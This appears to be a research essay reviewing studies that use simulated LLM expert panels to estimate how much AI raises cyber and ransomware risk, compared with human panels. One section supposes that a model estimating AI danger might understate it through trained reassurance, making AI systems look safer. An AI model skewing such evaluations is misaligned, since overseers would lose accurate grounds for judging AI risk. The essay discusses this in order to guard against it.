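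These tests also used a single round of estimates, so they provide no evidence that the mediator and the revision improve accuracy. The stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

A more relevant test would be whether simulated panels can predict the result of an uplift trial, such as the laboratory study that human forecasters misjudged. The test would need to use models whose training ended before the result came out.

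### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then gave their panels the five questions that two human groups had answered in SaferAI's malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. Opus 4.1's estimates were consistently higher and differed from group A's by 12.8 points.

Estimates close to group A's are far from group B's, by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right. When two groups disagree, it's also easy to be close to one of them. Someone who ignored AI and always answered 25%, the starting figure everyone received, would be only about 6 points from the final answers of group B's two remaining members. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report that the simulated experts in SaferAI's earlier experiments resembled the more conservative humans,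 whereas GPT-5.1 resembled the pilot's less conservative group. Which group a simulated panel resembles may therefore depend on the model and the prompt.

The models and the human experts differed most on the pilot's third puzzle, which is tedious rather than difficult. The models' estimates were 51% to 61% and the humans' 30% to 39%, perhaps because the models gave too much credit for solving it.

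In the larger ransomware study, the simulated panels stayed close to the nine human specialists on probabilities but not on open-ended quantities. These are the median answers for the most capable AI system:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough total of 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, up from 2,000 without AI. If success rates and damage stay fixed, and all other capabilities together add as much harm as the human panel's extra 10,000 attempts, cyber offence gets a weight of 0.5 from the human panel, 0.39 from GPT-5.1 and 0.94 from Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't help an organiser choose between the two models, because both models' panels cited the same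 limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates.

SaferAI's panel, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, erred in the other direction. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times the panel's. Judged against the same nine people, one model was far too high and another from the same company was far too low, although the prompts also differed.

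An error that affected only quantities would distort the weights. A capability that mainly attracts new criminals would get too little weight compared with one that mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed.

### When a narrow range lowers the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues had one cybersecurity specialist review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. The human comparison covered only one scenario, so the estimates for the other eight depend on that review. In two of those eight scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage.

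Part of the reason was a real argument. The simulated experts wrote that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges also lowered the result. The baseline figures often had a long tail of very high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace it with a narrower, more symmetric range. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is

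$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its lowest and highest values and $m$ is its peak. Take an invented baseline that runs from $0.1 million to $10 million per attack and peaks at $1 million. Its mean is $2.35 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks more damaging raises the peak to $1.2 million, but puts the highest value at only $3 million. The mean falls to $1.32 million, so the model shows AI reducing the damage by 44% when the expert meant the opposite.

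The human experts' distributions of total risk had heavier tails for more capable AI systems, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen yet. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern. This is a serious defect for catastrophic risk, since the tail contains most of the harm the weights are supposed to reflect.

The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder task, even though the prompt stated that the system could do all the easier ones too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their ranking did, or may have depended on how relevant each task looked.

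### An ambiguous ransom

One disagreement in the ransomware study came from different readings of the question. The worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000, and panellists had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts all took this to mean the amount paid by victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five instances instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Their reading was defensible, but using it would have counted the 30% twice, because the risk model already had a separate step for whether the victim pays.

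After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to say that the victim had paid, every instance's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The first-round median estimates for the most capable system were $700,000 from GPT-5.1, $1 million from Opus 4.1 and $750,000 from the human experts.

The feedback round made the problem worse. One Opus 4.1 instance had started from the intended figure, with an estimate of $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000, the instance cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that the original was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 instance kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Opus 4.1 never mentioned the multiplication in its written reasons, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning record. An organiser who reads only the final answers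 and stated reasons could easily miss such a mistake.

### Five personas, one model

In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points.

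Agreement among the five personas is therefore weak evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, five personas provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand would provide only as much as 1.25. Lorenz and Fritz accept that the final spread within a panel understates the uncertainty, and recommend looking instead at the first-round spread and the differences between base models. Using several base models is clearly better than adding personas, though models trained on much of the same text probably share some errors.

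Agreement with human experts has a similar weakness. The models' training data presumably included many of the threat reports and news stories the experts had read, and the models and experts received the same starting figures. If the experts overestimate how much AI helps criminals because the published cases are mostly successes, a model that learned from those cases may well do the same. Lorenz and Fritz found that the simulated panels matched humans best near the starting figures and worst when extrapolating far from them, as one would expect if much of the agreement came from sharing those figures.

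They reply that no test can prove an estimate of this kind right, whether a person or a model made it. They propose conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, such as accuracy on checkable questions and a sensible response to evidence, and treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. This is a reasonable way to reject bad estimators, but many estimators could pass and still give very different weights, as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 do.

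Murray, Quarks and colleagues argue that models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they are so much faster and cheaper. They expect accuracy to improve as models do, and they advise against using their present figures directly for decisions. (Fritz is also a co-author of the SaferAI study, so the two teams' findings are not entirely independent.)

### A model that sets its own standard

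A simulated panel would also let AI models help decide how dangerous AI models are. A model could understate the danger without any intent to deceive, for example if its developer trained it to sound reassuring about AI and that habit carried over into its estimates. If this halved the estimate for AI research alone, a weight of 0.4 would fall to 0.25 once the weights were rescaled to sum to 1, and systems that are good at AI research would look safer. Neither team lists this risk as a limitation.

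The organisers can easily word the questions to describe levels of capability without naming a system or its developer, and compare models from rival companies with downloadable ones that outsiders can inspect and rerun. These steps would expose a bias specific to one developer, but not one that all the models share. More capable models may forecast better, but they are also more likely to recognise what an estimate is for. People rather than models should therefore set the published weights.

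### Where simulated panels help

The best-supported use is testing questions before human experts see them. In a reply beneath *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the modelling team writes that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. The malware pilot had already lost two sets of answers to misreadings. An organiser could run each question through several base models for a few dollars, read the full reasoning and look for answers that start from different figures. In the ransom case, every GPT-5.1 instance flagged the inconsistency in the worksheet. The method won't catch every ambiguity, since people and models may misread different wordings.

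Simulated panels can also show which assumptions the human experts should spend time on. An organiser can change the safeguards, the catastrophe threshold or one piece of evidence while keeping everything else the same, which is hard with people who remember their earlier answers. If the estimate for biological assistance triples when the question leaves out DNA screening, the human panel should discuss screening. The organiser shouldn't use the tripling to set the weights, because there is no evidence yet that models respond to such changes by the right amount.

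The same caution applies to updating estimates between human panels. Lorenz and Fritz also used GPT-5.1 to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added observations made after 2018, the model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They do not claim that this was the right amount.

For AI risk weights, an organiser could run the same version of a model with and without a report of a new incident, and reconvene the human panel if the weights shift noticeably. If the two runs used different versions, the shift could come from the change of version, which might affect answers to the ransomware questions more than the incident would.
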